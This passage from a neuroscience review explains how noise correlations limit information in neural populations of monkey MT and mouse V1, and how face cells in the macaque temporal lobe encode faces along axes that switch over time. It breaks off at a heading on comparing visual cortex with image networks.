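The formula also assumes that the noise stays independent when the tuning gets narrower. A cortical network cannot carry more information about the stimulus than its inputs supply. If connections among its cells narrow its tuning curves and the formula predicts more information than the input contains, the assumption must be wrong. In 2004 Peggy Seriès, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget compared simulated V1 networks that sharpened their tuning through such connections with networks that inherited their tuning from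 the input. The sharpening networks carried much less information, because the connections that narrowed the curves also correlated the noise.

### Single cells and the monkey's judgement

In 1992 Kenneth Britten, Michael Shadlen and two colleagues compared how well single cells and whole monkeys could judge the direction of motion. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots for two seconds and reported which of two opposite directions it was moving in. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random, and the task got harder as the share moving together fell. During the same trials, the experimenters recorded from an MT cell, after matching the position, speed and direction of the dots to what that cell responded to best.

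To score the cell, they calculated how often a spike count for its preferred direction would exceed one for the opposite direction. This is how often an observer would judge the direction correctly from only this cell and a hypothetical cell with the opposite preference. The typical MT cell was about as sensitive as the monkey, and some cells were more sensitive.

The monkey has thousands of MT cells and relies on them, since electrical stimulation of MT shifts its choices. If their noise were independent, pooling 100 equally good cells would make the monkey ten times as sensitive as any one of them. In 1994, Ehud Zohary, Shadlen and William Newsome proposed that the noise is not independent. They repeatedly showed the same stimulus while recording pairs of neighbouring MT cells, and found that when one cell fired more than usual, the other tended to as well. This shared variation, called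 noise correlation, had an average coefficient of only 0.12 and occurred mainly between cells with similar preferences. *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* (Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2016) reports mean correlations of 0.01 to 0.2 across many later studies.

### Averaging correlated cells

A correlation of 0.12 sounds harmless, and between two cells it nearly is. The trouble comes from the number of pairs. Suppose *N* cells each have variance *v*, and each pair has a correlation *c*. The variance of their sum contains *N* terms of size *v*, one for each cell, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of size *cv*, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

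variance = (*v*/*N*) (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*) = *v* (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*).

If *N* cells each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation *c*, the variance of their average is *cv* + (1 − *c*)*v*/*N*. The second term shrinks as the population grows, but the first stays at *cv*. The average of *n* independent cells has variance *v*/*n*, so averaging *N* correlated cells is as precise as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*c*) independent ones. With *c* = 0.12, 10 correlated cells are equivalent to about 4.8 independent cells, 100 to about 7.8, and 1,000 to about 8.3.

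| Cells averaged | Equivalent number of independent cells |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.27 |
| No limit | 8.33 |

When the noise in different cells has correlation *c*, a pooled population can match at most 1/*c* independent cells. With a correlation of about 0.12, that limit is a little over eight independent cells, and 100 correlated cells already get most of the way there. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) derives the same limit for cells that are either on or off. With a correlation of 0.1, their signal-to-noise ratio is 9 for 100 cells and 10 for 1,000, whereas independent cells would reach 100 and 1,000.

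Eight independent cells would still make the monkey nearly three times as sensitive as one cell (the square root of 8.3 is 2.9). In 1996 Shadlen and colleagues accounted for the remaining gap between predicted and actual sensitivity with a model of how the monkey pools cells. In the model, the decision draws on at least 100 weakly correlated cells, including many that are poorly matched to the stimulus, and a little more noise enters after the pooling. Britten's comparison had favoured the single cell because the experimenters tailored the dots to it. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded from mouse V1, using the same gratings for every cell and showing them for only half a second. Single cells were far less sensitive than the recorded population.

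The ceiling of eight cells applies to a plain average, but a monkey choosing between up and down can subtract the activity of cells that prefer down from that of cells that prefer up, which cancels the noise the two groups share. If the correlation is *c* within each group and *c*′ between them, the variance of the difference levels off at a value proportional to *c* − *c*′ as cells are added. If every pair of cells had a correlation of 0.12, whatever their preferences, subtraction would remove the ceiling. The proposal of Zohary and colleagues therefore depends on their finding that correlations are stronger between cells with similar preferences.

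### Correlations that hurt and correlations that help

Averbeck, Latham and Pouget, in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, give the general rule for two cells. Positive noise correlation makes two stimuli harder to tell apart if both cells' mean responses rise from one stimulus to the other, because a shared upward fluctuation looks like the change in the stimulus. It makes them easier to tell apart if one cell's mean response rises and the other's falls.

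Suppose two cells each have a response variance of 1, and a change in the stimulus shifts each cell's mean response by 1. If their noise is uncorrelated, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is 2. With a noise correlation of 0.2, it is 1.67 if the means shift in the same direction and 2.5 if they shift in opposite directions. With the same correlation, if only the first cell's mean shifts, the second cell still raises the ratio from 1 to 1.04, because its activity reveals part of the first cell's noise, which the decoder can subtract. For this reason, Kafashan and colleagues kept untuned cells, about a third of their recorded population, in their analysis.

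For any number of cells, the measure that takes correlations into account is the linear Fisher information,

*I* = **f**′ᵀ *Q*⁻¹ **f**′,

where **f**′ lists the slopes of the cells' tuning curves and *Q* is the covariance matrix of their responses, with each cell's variance on the diagonal and the shared variance of each pair off it. The inverse of *I* is the smallest variance that a linear readout can achieve. For independent Poisson cells, *Q* has zeros off the diagonal and the formula turns back into *T* Σ *f*ᵢ′²/*f*ᵢ.

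Averbeck and colleagues used Fisher information to show that the effect of correlations in a pair of neurons can be a poor guide to their effect in a population. In their model, cells have bell-shaped tuning, and the strongest correlations are 0.1 and occur between cells with similar preferences. These correlations change the information in a pair by less than 1%, but reduce the information in a few thousand cells almost 25-fold. Experimenters lose the correlations when they record cells one at a time, or when they shuffle trials so that each cell's response comes from a different trial, and they can then badly misjudge how much information the population carries. The populations that Georgopoulos and colleagues pooled from motor cortex have this weakness. *State dependence of stimulus-induced variability tuning in macaque MT* simulates MT populations from cells recorded mostly one at a time,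 and therefore treats the precision of its simulated populations as a relative measure.

Kohn and colleagues explain the harm from shared noise by lining up the cells in order of preferred stimulus. A bar then produces a hill of activity centred on the cells that prefer its angle, and a decoder reads the angle from the hill's position. If all pairs of cells are equally correlated, the shared noise raises and lowers the whole hill without shifting it sideways, and the estimate hardly changes. If only cells with similar preferences share noise, the hill becomes lopsided, and some of this distortion looks like a shift to one side. If the tuning curves also all have the same shape, information then levels off as cells are added.

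For some years this seemed to settle the question, since experimenters kept finding this pattern of correlations in visual cortex. But real tuning curves vary in height and width. When theorists included this variation in their models, the same correlations no longer capped precision, because the decoder can combine cells so that the shared noise cancels.

### Noise along the signal

In 2014 Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues identified the kind of noise that no choice of weights can remove. When the angle of a bar changes slightly, the population response moves through activity space in the direction **f**′. Noise that moves the response in exactly that direction is indistinguishable from a real change of angle. They called the resulting correlations differential correlations, and they add one term to the covariance matrix:

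*Q* = *Q*₀ + ε **f**′**f**′ᵀ.

Here *Q*₀ is the rest of the noise, and the extra covariance between two cells is ε times the product of their slopes. If *I*₀ is the information that the population would carry without the extra term, the information it does carry is

*I* = *I*₀ / (1 + ε*I*₀).

Taking the reciprocal of the formula gives 1/*I* = 1/*I*₀ + ε, so the variance of the best estimate is ε larger than it would otherwise be, as if the bar jittered from trial to trial with variance ε. Adding cells reduces 1/*I*₀ towards zero but does not change ε.

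Suppose the population of 180 cells with an error of 0.9 degrees grows without any other change, and differential correlations correspond to a jitter of half a degree, so ε is 0.25 square degrees.

| Cells | Error with independent noise | Error with differential correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.89° | 1.02° |
| 1,800 | 0.28° | 0.57° |
| 18,000 | 0.09° | 0.51° |
| 180,000 | 0.03° | 0.50° |

These correlations are very hard to detect in pairs of neurons. For two of the most informative cells in the example, both tuned 28 degrees from the bar on the same side, the extra term amounts to a correlation of less than 0.005. Typical correlations are much larger, from 0.01 to 0.2, but most of that correlation does not limit information. An experimenter who measures a correlation of 0.12 can therefore infer little about the ceiling on information without knowing how the noise lines up with **f**′.

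Some noise of this kind is to be expected because, as *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out, cortical cells get their input from a smaller number of cells, and any noise in that input looks just like signal when it reaches the cortex. Direct evidence is scarcer. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, a study of cells that respond to depth, found that pairs with a larger product of tuning-curve slopes had stronger correlations in their spike timing, as differential correlations would produce. The correlations got weaker over longer time windows.

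### Recordings from hundreds and thousands of cells

Since pairs of cells cannot settle the question, experimenters measured how information grows with the number of cells. In 2020 Oleg Rumyantsev and colleagues recorded calcium signals from large parts of the visual cortex of five mice, using a microscope with 16 laser beams. The mice saw moving gratings tilted 30 degrees one way or the other, a few hundred times each. The information that distinguished the two gratings levelled off in populations of 800 to 1,300 cells. The largest component of the shared noise was perpendicular to the signal and did not limit the information. The components that did were about ten times smaller, but they grew in proportion to the number of cells, as the theory predicts.

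Kafashan and colleagues recorded fewer cells, 329 at a time on average, but showed eight directions of motion with hundreds of repeats of each. Information about direction grew more slowly than the number of cells. When they shuffled the trials to remove the correlations, it grew in proportion to the number of cells. They then fitted the formula 1/*I* = 1/(*cN*) + 1/*I*∞, in which *c* is now the information each cell would add if there were no ceiling and *I*∞ is the ceiling. A plot of 1/*I* against 1/*N* was an almost perfectly straight line that met the vertical axis above zero, which implies that the ceiling is finite.

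From the fit, they estimated that tens of thousands of cells carry 95% of the available information. Their conservative estimate is 48,000, while counts of the cells in mouse V1 range from 283,000 to 655,500. The best 30% of cells for one pair of directions did much worse on another pair, so no small group of specialized cells carried the information. When they raised the contrast of the gratings from 10% to 25%, the estimated ceiling on information rose in three of the four sessions where the recorded information had clearly increased, as expected if the ceiling depends on input from the eyes.

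This is a long extrapolation. By the fitted formula, reaching 95% of the ceiling takes 19 times as many cells as reaching half of it. If 20,000 cells reach 95%, about 1,050 reach half, and the 329 recorded cells reach only about a quarter. The main statistical comparison also tested a ceiling against growth in direct proportion to the number of cells, and did not include slower growth that never stops.

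Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded about 20,000 cells at once in most experiments and up to 50,000 in some. In the most demanding test, they showed gratings at angles between 43 and 47 degrees, with about 1,000 trials per degree, and trained a linear decoder to classify each as above or below 45 degrees. The decoder reached 75% correct at a difference of 0.35 degrees. In higher visual areas, the threshold was 0.37 degrees.

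The correlations mattered here too. With gratings at all angles, a decoder that treated the cells as independent had a median error of 2.3 degrees, while a linear decoder that took the correlations into account had an error of 1.0 degrees. When the experimenters applied the independent decoder separately to two halves of the cells, it tended to make the same errors on both. So a large part of the shared noise made the simple decoder less accurate without removing information that a better decoder could use. The threshold was still falling as the experimenters added cells and trials.

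A threshold of 0.35 degrees corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 degrees, so if differential correlations exist in these recordings, ε is at most about 0.27 square degrees. Each group attributes the disagreement to the other's methods. In a report by Janelia, where Stringer and colleagues did the work, Marius Pachitariu suggests that the earlier studies recorded too few cells to measure such fine differences. Kafashan and colleagues reply that the larger recordings scanned each cell only about three times a second, compared with 30 times in theirs. Slower scanning adds recording noise that is independent between cells, so more cells are needed to detect a limit on information. Both points can be true, but recording noise can only make the cells look less informative than they are, so it cannot have produced the fine threshold.

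### How the noise grows

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed the 43-to-47-degree recordings from five mice. They measured how the noise changes as the population grows, rather than fitting a curve to the information.

On repeated trials, the population's responses form an elongated cloud in activity space. The cloud has a longest axis, a next longest, and so on, one axis for each cell. If λᵢ is the variance along axis *i* and θᵢ is the angle between that axis and **f**′, the linear Fisher information is

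*I* = |**f**′|² Σ cos²θᵢ / λᵢ.

The squared length of **f**′ grows in proportion to the number of cells, since each new cell adds its own squared slope. If the noise variance along an axis also grows in proportion to the number of cells, that axis's contribution to the information levels off. The total information levels off only if the share of **f**′ outside such axes shrinks toward zero fast enough as the population grows. Even a small share of the signal along low-noise axes can keep the information growing.

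In the mouse data, the variance of the leading axes grew in proportion to the number of cells, so a ceiling on information was possible. The share of the signal along each axis was proportional to the axis's variance raised to a power γ. Information grows in proportion to the number of cells when γ is 1 and has a ceiling when γ is 2. For one mouse, the change from unlimited growth to a ceiling came at a γ of 1.86, and the measured γ was 1.42. At that value, information grows roughly as the square root of the number of cells, without limit. The other four mice gave the same result, and correcting for the limited number of trials lowered γ further, to 1.26 on average.

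Moosavi and colleagues also explain how the earlier studies could have found a ceiling where there was none. Rumyantsev and colleagues had reduced each population response to five dimensions before measuring its information, and the same procedure produced a ceiling in simulated data whose information had no limit. The mouse data of Kafashan and colleagues add to this concern, since the noisiest axes that held 90% of the variance held only 59% of the information. Rumyantsev and colleagues had also tested a decoder that used all the cells, and its performance levelled off as well, but Moreno-Bote's group had already shown that this can happen with a slightly imperfect decoder even when the information keeps growing. The formula used for curve fitting, *I*₀/(1 + ε*I*₀), can closely match a finite stretch of data whether or not ε is really zero, because nobody knows in advance how *I*₀ grows.

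Moreno-Bote and colleagues proved that only differential correlations can limit information, but their proof was limited to particular kinds of covariance. Moosavi and colleagues strengthened the theory by proving that if information rises towards a ceiling as random samples of a fixed population grow, the noise must contain differential correlations.

Their own conclusion is also an extrapolation. They estimated γ in the first mouse from samples of 1,000 to 2,500 cells, and a very small ε might show up only in much larger samples. Information in the brain must also level off somewhere, because the cortex cannot hold more information about a grating than the retina does. Averbeck and colleagues made this point in their review, and said the open question was how quickly the information levels off and how far below the limit set by the input. The evidence now favours a high limit, if the cortex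 sets one at all. Going from 20,000 cells to 300,000, about the size of mouse V1, would multiply the information by four under the square-root rule and cut the threshold from 0.35 degrees to less than 0.2. The curve that Stringer's group fitted to its own data levelled off at about 0.1 degrees, so the two predicted thresholds hardly differ at the real size of V1.

### Finer than the mouse

Mice perform far worse than this. In a behavioural experiment that Stringer and colleagues cite, mice could tell apart orientations only when they differed by about 29 degrees, some 80 times the neural threshold. Other laboratories have found lower thresholds, and Kafashan and colleagues list values for mice from 6.6 degrees up to 30 or 40, depending on the task. Even the lowest is nearly 20 times the neural threshold, which is also below the roughly 1 degree that trained humans achieve.

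Some of the gap could come from the gratings used in the test. They filled the screen and always had their stripes in the same place, so a small rotation shifted the stripes near the edge of the screen considerably, and a decoder could have used those shifts. But when the experimenters varied the position of the stripes at random, shrank the grating to a small patch, or showed faint moving gratings, the threshold rose to at most about 1.9 degrees, compared with about 1.1 for the standard grating with the same number of trials. Whether the mouse was running or stationary also made little difference.

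Timing and contrast probably matter more in everyday vision. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that mice reach their best performance on an orientation task within a tenth of a second. Stimuli the mice could barely see activated very few V1 cells, and did so unreliably, so the orientation could not be identified from any single cell. Combining cells quickly improved the result. The orientation of a high-contrast grating shown for three-quarters of a second is much easier to identify.

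Stringer and colleagues conclude that the parts of the brain that read V1 limit discrimination. When they recorded from mice trained on a discrimination task, variability in V1 did not explain variability in the animals' choices. Activity related to the choices arose instead across non-sensory areas. This is hard to reconcile with the older account of MT, in which noise shared among sensory neurons explained why a monkey does no better than a single neuron. But the species, brain area and task all differ, and the monkeys were judging between opposite directions of faint motion, a stimulus that is itself noisy.

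It is less clear why the rest of the mouse's brain would fail to use the information. A sufficiently precise readout is not especially hard to learn. In simulations with the recorded activity, a single artificial unit that adjusted its weights after each trial, using only whether its answer was right or wrong, got 81% correct on gratings within 2 degrees of the reference. The best linear decoder, with access to all the trials at once, got 85%. A mouse may never learn such weights because fine differences in tilt rarely matter to it, or it may use the information for something it cannot report by licking a spout or turning a wheel, such as steering its movements.

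## Faces in the monkey temporal lobe

One number describes the angle of a grating, and two or three describe the direction of a reach. Faces differ in dozens of ways at once, from the spacing of the eyes to the tone of the skin, and it is hard to guess which of these differences will change a neuron's firing. The neurons that respond to faces are in the inferotemporal cortex, a large region of the monkey's temporal lobe used for object recognition.

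Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, made these cells easy to find. It shows several small areas of this cortex, called face patches, that respond much more strongly to faces than to fruit, gadgets or bodies. The patches are connected to each other, and electrically stimulating them distorts a monkey's perception of faces but not of other objects.

### Cartoon faces

Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, recorded from the middle face patch of three monkeys and found that 94% of 286 cells were selective for faces. To learn which differences between faces affected these cells' responses, they used cartoons, which have far fewer adjustable parts than photographs. The cells' average response to a cartoon face was 83% of their response to a real one, compared with 17% for other objects.

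The cartoons had 19 adjustable measurements, such as the ratio of the face's height to its width, the size of the irises and the slant of the eyebrows. Each measurement had 11 possible values, and the computer picked new values for all of them every 117 milliseconds. Of 272 cells, 90% were tuned to at least one measurement. These cells were tuned to about three measurements on average, and none was tuned to all 19. More than half the cells were tuned to the face's proportions and nearly half to iris size, but hardly any to the nose or mouth.

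Most of the tuning curves were ramps, and 62% of them peaked at the end of the range. Some of these extremes don't occur in nature. The eyes, for example, ranged from almost merged to touching the edges of the face. As with the muscle nerve, the preferred stimulus of such a cell mostly reflects the range tested. A low firing rate gives as much information about the measurement as a high one.

A cell's tuning to one feature also depended on the rest of the face. When the experimenters removed everything except the feature a cell was tuned to, 14 of 49 cells lost their tuning, and in the others the ramp kept its shape but was on average less than half as steep. When they turned the cartoons upside down, tuning to eyebrows disappeared and tuning to mouths appeared. An upside-down mouth sits about where the eyebrows of an upright face would be, so the cells seem to interpret a feature by its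 position within an upright face.

### Rebuilding faces from 205 cells

About three measurements per cell suggested a general rule, but cartoons leave out most of what makes a real face recognizable. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) used realistic faces that a computer could vary in 50 ways.

They started with photographs of 200 people and marked 58 landmarks on each, such as points along the outline of the face and around the eyes. The positions of the landmarks describe the face's shape. They then warped each photograph to move its landmarks to the average positions, which removed the shape and left the face's appearance, meaning its skin tone, shading and texture. They found the 25 independent directions in which the 200 faces varied most in shape, and did the same for appearance. Each face is then described by 50 numbers, which are its coordinates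 in a 50-dimensional face space with the average face at the origin. Most dimensions change several parts of the face together. The first shape dimension, for example, alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 random faces from this space and showed each one to two monkeys for 150 milliseconds, three to five times per cell. They recorded 106 cells in the middle patches, ML and MF, and 99 in AM, the patch furthest forward in the inferotemporal cortex. Cells in the middle patches mostly responded to shape, and cells in AM mostly responded to appearance.

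To decode the faces, they fitted a linear readout that predicted the 50 numbers from the cells' spike counts. They used 1,999 faces to set the weights, predicted the numbers for the remaining face, and repeated this for every face. Feeding the predicted numbers into the face generator produced a picture of the face the monkey had seen. When they compared each prediction with 40 candidate faces, the closest candidate was the right one about 75% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. People who saw a rebuilt face next to the original and one other random face picked the original 88% of the time, and 70% of the time when the other face was the closest lookalike among 39.

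The rebuilt faces are impressive, but two features of the method made them easier to produce. The test faces came from the same generator as the training faces, so the decoder only had to find 50 numbers, which the generator always turned into a plausible face. Chang and Tsao also recorded the cells one after another, so the pooled responses contain none of the noise that the cells would have shared if recorded together.

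### The axis code

The decoder worked because each cell's response was close to a linear function of the 50 numbers:

*r* = *b* + *k* (**c** · **f**),

where **f** lists the coordinates of the face, **c** is an arrow of length one in face space, *b* is the response to the average face and *k* is the steepness of the ramp. The product **c** · **f** is the projection of the face onto the arrow, or how far the face lies from the average in that direction. Researchers call the arrow the cell's preferred axis and the scheme the axis code. It has the same form as cosine tuning in the motor cortex.

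The cell's response depends only on the projection, so moving a face at right angles to the preferred axis should not change it. Two faces can therefore look different to us and still give the same response. This example uses a face space with only two dimensions, face width and eye spacing, both measured in standard deviations from the average. One cell has the axis (0.6, 0.8), a *b* of 20 spikes per second and a *k* of 10. A second cell has the same *b* and *k*, but its axis is (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the first. The last column shows a different kind of cell, which stores face A as a template. It fires at 30 spikes per second for A, and its rate drops by 5 for each unit of distance from A.

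| Face | Width, eye spacing | First axis cell | Second axis cell | Template cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B | (2.2, −0.4) | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| C | (−1.0, 2.0) | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| D | (1.2, 1.6) | 40 | 20 | 25 |

Face B is very wide with eyes slightly close together, and face C is narrow with eyes very far apart. The first axis cell fires at 30 spikes per second for A, B and C, but the second cell's firing rate easily distinguishes them. Together, the two cells also give each face's exact coordinates. For face B, the projections onto the two axes are 1 and 2, so the width is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 and the eye spacing is 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4.

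In the full face space, the faces that give a cell the same response fill a flat 49-dimensional slice at right angles to its axis. To test this, Chang and Tsao worked out a cell's axis while still recording from it, then generated 144 new faces that varied along the axis and along one direction perpendicular to it. Across 22 cells, responses varied only 8.5% as much along the perpendicular direction as along the axis, even though faces that differed only in the perpendicular direction could look like completely different people.

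### Axes or stored exemplars

The template cell in the table illustrates exemplar coding, in which a cell stores a particular face and responds more weakly the less a face resembles it. Many models of object recognition included such cells, and AM seemed to contain them. Some AM cells responded to only a few people's faces, whichever way the head was turned, much like cells in the human temporal lobe that respond to one familiar person.

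The two schemes make different predictions. From A to D, the first axis cell's response keeps rising, while the template cell's falls. Moving from A to B or C leaves the axis cell's response unchanged but lowers the template cell's. In the recordings, AM cells had almost flat tuning perpendicular to their axes, unlike simulated template cells with the same noise and selectivity. When Chang and Tsao fitted both models to 32 cells and predicted their responses to 100 new faces, the axis model explained 57% of the variance and the exemplar model 42%. Only about 71% of the variance was repeatable from trial to trial, so the axis model explained about four-fifths of what any model could.

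The highly selective AM cells also turned out to have axes, but their responses, unlike those of the other cells, rose steeply only near the far end. A cell that fires only for faces more than 1.5 standard deviations out along its axis would respond to about 7% of faces. In a set of 25, it would respond to only one or two and would seem to be tuned to particular people. A larger set would include other faces that drive it just as well but look nothing like the first ones, because they differ in the 49 directions that don't affect the cell's response.

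In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) objected that it had not "cracked the code" of face recognition, as its publicity claimed. They pointed out that researchers had long known that face cells fire at different rates for different people and had already proposed a population code, so the rival idea of one cell per face was a straw man. This is a fair criticism of the publicity but overlooks much of the experiment. The exemplar model that Chang and Tsao tested is also a population code, with graded responses and many cells active for each face, and the results could have favored it.

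Axis cells also have practical advantages. In simulations, Chang and Tsao trained a small network to identify one of 200 faces from the responses of ten cells. Axis cells did better than exemplar cells whenever the face space had more than three dimensions. With 200 cells and little noise, exemplar cells did better in low-dimensional spaces, and the two were about equal above six dimensions. With a lot of noise, axis cells did better above three dimensions, because the network could average over many cells that each carried part of the information. A linear readout of axis cells can also recover information other than identity, such as a person's sex or a change in a familiar face.

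Chang and Tsao suggested that the brain might represent other objects with similar coordinates. Cao and colleagues (2025) note that brain imaging has since found signs of axis coding for faces in humans.

### Responses to other objects

Almost all of this work used only faces, so it couldn't show whether the code is specific to them. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, recorded from cells in and around face patches while monkeys looked at hundreds of other objects. The cells gave graded responses to these objects, and the pattern of a cell's responses predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape did not explain this link. The responses to objects also revealed things about a cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not.

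This fits earlier results from some of the same researchers. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) noted that face cells also respond to some extent to clocks, fruit and single eyes. They used a computer to evolve images that drove face cells strongly, without limiting the search to pictures of real things. They concluded that visual features describe these cells better than the category "face" does.

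On this view, a face cell has an axis in a space that describes all objects, and faces lie far out along it. Image-recognition networks that learn to classify many kinds of objects can supply the coordinates of this space, and they predict the responses of face cells fairly well. The older view holds that the brain first detects a face and then applies specialized processing to it. It draws on the finding that people judge a nose or mouth best within a whole upright face. Freiwald and colleagues found a similar effect in face cells, whose response ramps were steeper when the whole face was present.

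The two views make different predictions about a cell's axis. If there is a single code for all objects, a cell's axis should be the same whether an experimenter works it out using only faces or only chairs, tools and vegetables.

### Familiar faces

Familiar faces gave a first sign that a face cell could have more than one axis. Liang She, Marcus Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, showed monkeys pictures and videos of the same monkey faces every day for at least a month. They then mixed the 36 familiar faces with 1,000 unfamiliar ones and recorded from AM and from two patches outside the inferotemporal cortex proper, one in the perirhinal cortex, which is important for visual memory, and one at the tip of the temporal lobe.

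At first, AM cells used the same axis for familiar and unfamiliar faces, but the two axes began to diverge about 105 milliseconds after a face appeared. The same happened later in the perirhinal patch, but not at the tip of the temporal lobe. The familiar faces that drove a cell hardest were often in the middle of its ramp for unfamiliar faces, so the cells were not just responding more strongly or weakly to familiar faces. A decoder trained on early responses to unfamiliar faces could reconstruct familiar ones, but a decoder trained on later responses did badly.

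The average firing rate was a poor guide to familiarity. Many earlier studies had found weaker responses to familiar images, and She and colleagues found the same when about two-thirds of the faces shown were familiar, but responses to familiar faces were stronger when those faces were rare (36 among 1,000). In AM, a decoder could tell familiar faces from unfamiliar ones after 95 milliseconds, before the axes diverged. The early responses to familiar faces had the same arrangement in activity space as the responses to unfamiliar ones, but the whole arrangement was shifted perpendicular to the directions that carried the facial features.

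She and colleagues also silenced the perirhinal patch with a drug to test whether it caused the change in AM. AM cells then responded differently, but their axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces still diverged. The team speculated, but did not test, that the second code lets the same cells store more memories without disturbing the perception of new faces.

### A switch within one response

*Dynamic Suppression of Average Facial Structure Shapes Neural Tuning* had also reported that the tuning of face cells changes after the first burst of spikes. Cells in three patches responded to a face at first, then reduced their firing if the face was close to average. This suppression is hard to reconcile with a cell that is tuned along one axis and has flat tuning in every perpendicular direction, but it would be easy to miss in a spike count over the whole response.

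Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested the single-code view. They recorded with Neuropixels probes in ML and AM while three monkeys looked at more than a thousand human faces and 1,392 other objects. They built a 60-dimensional object space from the internal activity of an image-recognition network. For each cell, they calculated one axis from its responses to objects and another from its responses to faces.

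The two axes were almost unrelated. Nearly all the axes from objects pointed toward the region of the space where faces lie, as expected from Vinken and colleagues' findings, since a cell with such an axis prefers faces. The axes from faces pointed in all directions, and neither axis predicted any of the responses to the other kind of image.

They then repeated the analysis in windows of 20 milliseconds. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's axis for faces matched its axis for objects. Around 100 milliseconds, the face axis changed, and the change took less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of ML cells the axis flipped in the two main dimensions of the object space, so the cells tended to respond least to the faces that had driven them most. Cells also became tuned to finer differences between faces, and fewer of them fired for each face. In AM, the axis flipped in 57%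 of cells, somewhat later. The axis for objects stayed the same throughout.

| Time after a face appears | What a typical ML cell's axis does |
|---|---|
| 50–100 ms | Matches its axis for objects and points toward faces |
| About 100 ms | Changes within 20 ms |
| From 120 ms | Points in a new direction, which differs from cell to cell, and stays stable |

The early code works well for detecting faces, because every cell fires faster as an image becomes more face-like. It is poor for telling faces apart, because cells with similar axes give similar information, like motor cortex cells with similar preferred directions. Shi and colleagues tested this by reconstructing faces from the spikes in an early window and in a late one. The early window gave better reconstructions with few cells, since its shared axes follow the largest differences between faces, but the late window was better with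 many cells. A decoder trained on one window and tested on the other failed completely.

A strong response is not enough to trigger the switch. Pictures of headless animal bodies drove the cells harder than some faces did but produced no switch, while some degraded pictures of faces drove them weakly and still produced one. The switch was clear for individual human and monkey faces, varied for dogs' faces, and was weaker for objects that look like faces. Cells outside the face patches often changed their axes for their own preferred images, but less consistently.

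Shi and colleagues attribute the switch to connections within the patch. It happens later in AM than in ML, so feedback from AM can't cause it in ML, and a simple model in which cells inhibit their neighbours reproduced the switch. Feedback from elsewhere remains possible. Tsao, who led the research, told The Transmitter (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026) that early results point to local circuits but that the group doesn't yet have "clinching evidence".

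### What remains of the tuning curve

The earlier axis measurements are consistent with the switch. If a cell's firing rate follows one axis before the switch and another after it, its spike count over the whole response is the sum of the two projections, which is itself a projection onto a third axis between them. Chang and Tsao counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so the axes they found are blends of the two, and most of that window falls after the switch.

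Such a blend can hide a cell's tuning. If the first axis cell in the table responded for 100 milliseconds and its axis flipped completely halfway through, it would fire at 40 spikes per second and then at 0 for face D, at 30 and then at 10 for face A, and at 20 throughout for the average face. Each of these faces would produce 2 spikes in total, so a count over the full 100 milliseconds would make the cell look untuned, although its rate depended strongly on the face at every moment.

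A tuning curve for a face cell therefore has to specify the time window and the kind of image as well as the property on the horizontal axis. Motor cortex raised a similar problem, since a cell's preferred direction can change during a reach. But during a reach the arm is moving and the task changes from moment to moment, while a face cell's tuning can change even though the picture on the screen stays the same.

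Outside researchers largely welcomed the result. Laura Gwilliams, a psychologist at Stanford, told The Transmitter that the field needs to rethink how neurons code information. Shahab Bakhtiari of the Université de Montréal said that the two sides of the debate had been looking at the same cells at different times. Grace Lindsay of New York University went further, saying that the field should give up strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has a fixed response to certain stimuli. That may be too sweeping, because the same cells kept a fixed axis for all non-face objects.

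Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, accepted the switch but doubted that it marks a change from detecting faces to telling them apart. It could also reflect a change in how the brain organizes the image, or in what the monkey consciously sees. The better reconstructions after the switch show that information about identity is present, but the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, so the experiment can't show that they used it. Shi replied that the interpretations may describe the same event at different levels. The group plans to train monkeys to report when they see a face.

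Tsao's group has since found a faster alternation, between neural representations of two images. When each eye sees a different image, a person or monkey perceives one for a few seconds and then the other. According to The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026), a population of cells in inferotemporal and prefrontal cortex represents the two images in turn, switching about every 60 milliseconds, even while perception stays on one. A spike count over 300 milliseconds would combine activity from about five of these periods.

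## Comparing visual cortex with image networks

Shi and colleagues took the coordinates of their object space from the internal activity of an image-recognition network. It is hard to measure how closely such a network resembles the visual cortex, because a layer may contain tens of thousands of units, an experiment may record a few hundred neurons, and no neuron corresponds to any particular unit. Researchers therefore have to compare whole populations, and each method is sensitive to some differences and not to others.

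### Regression from units to neurons

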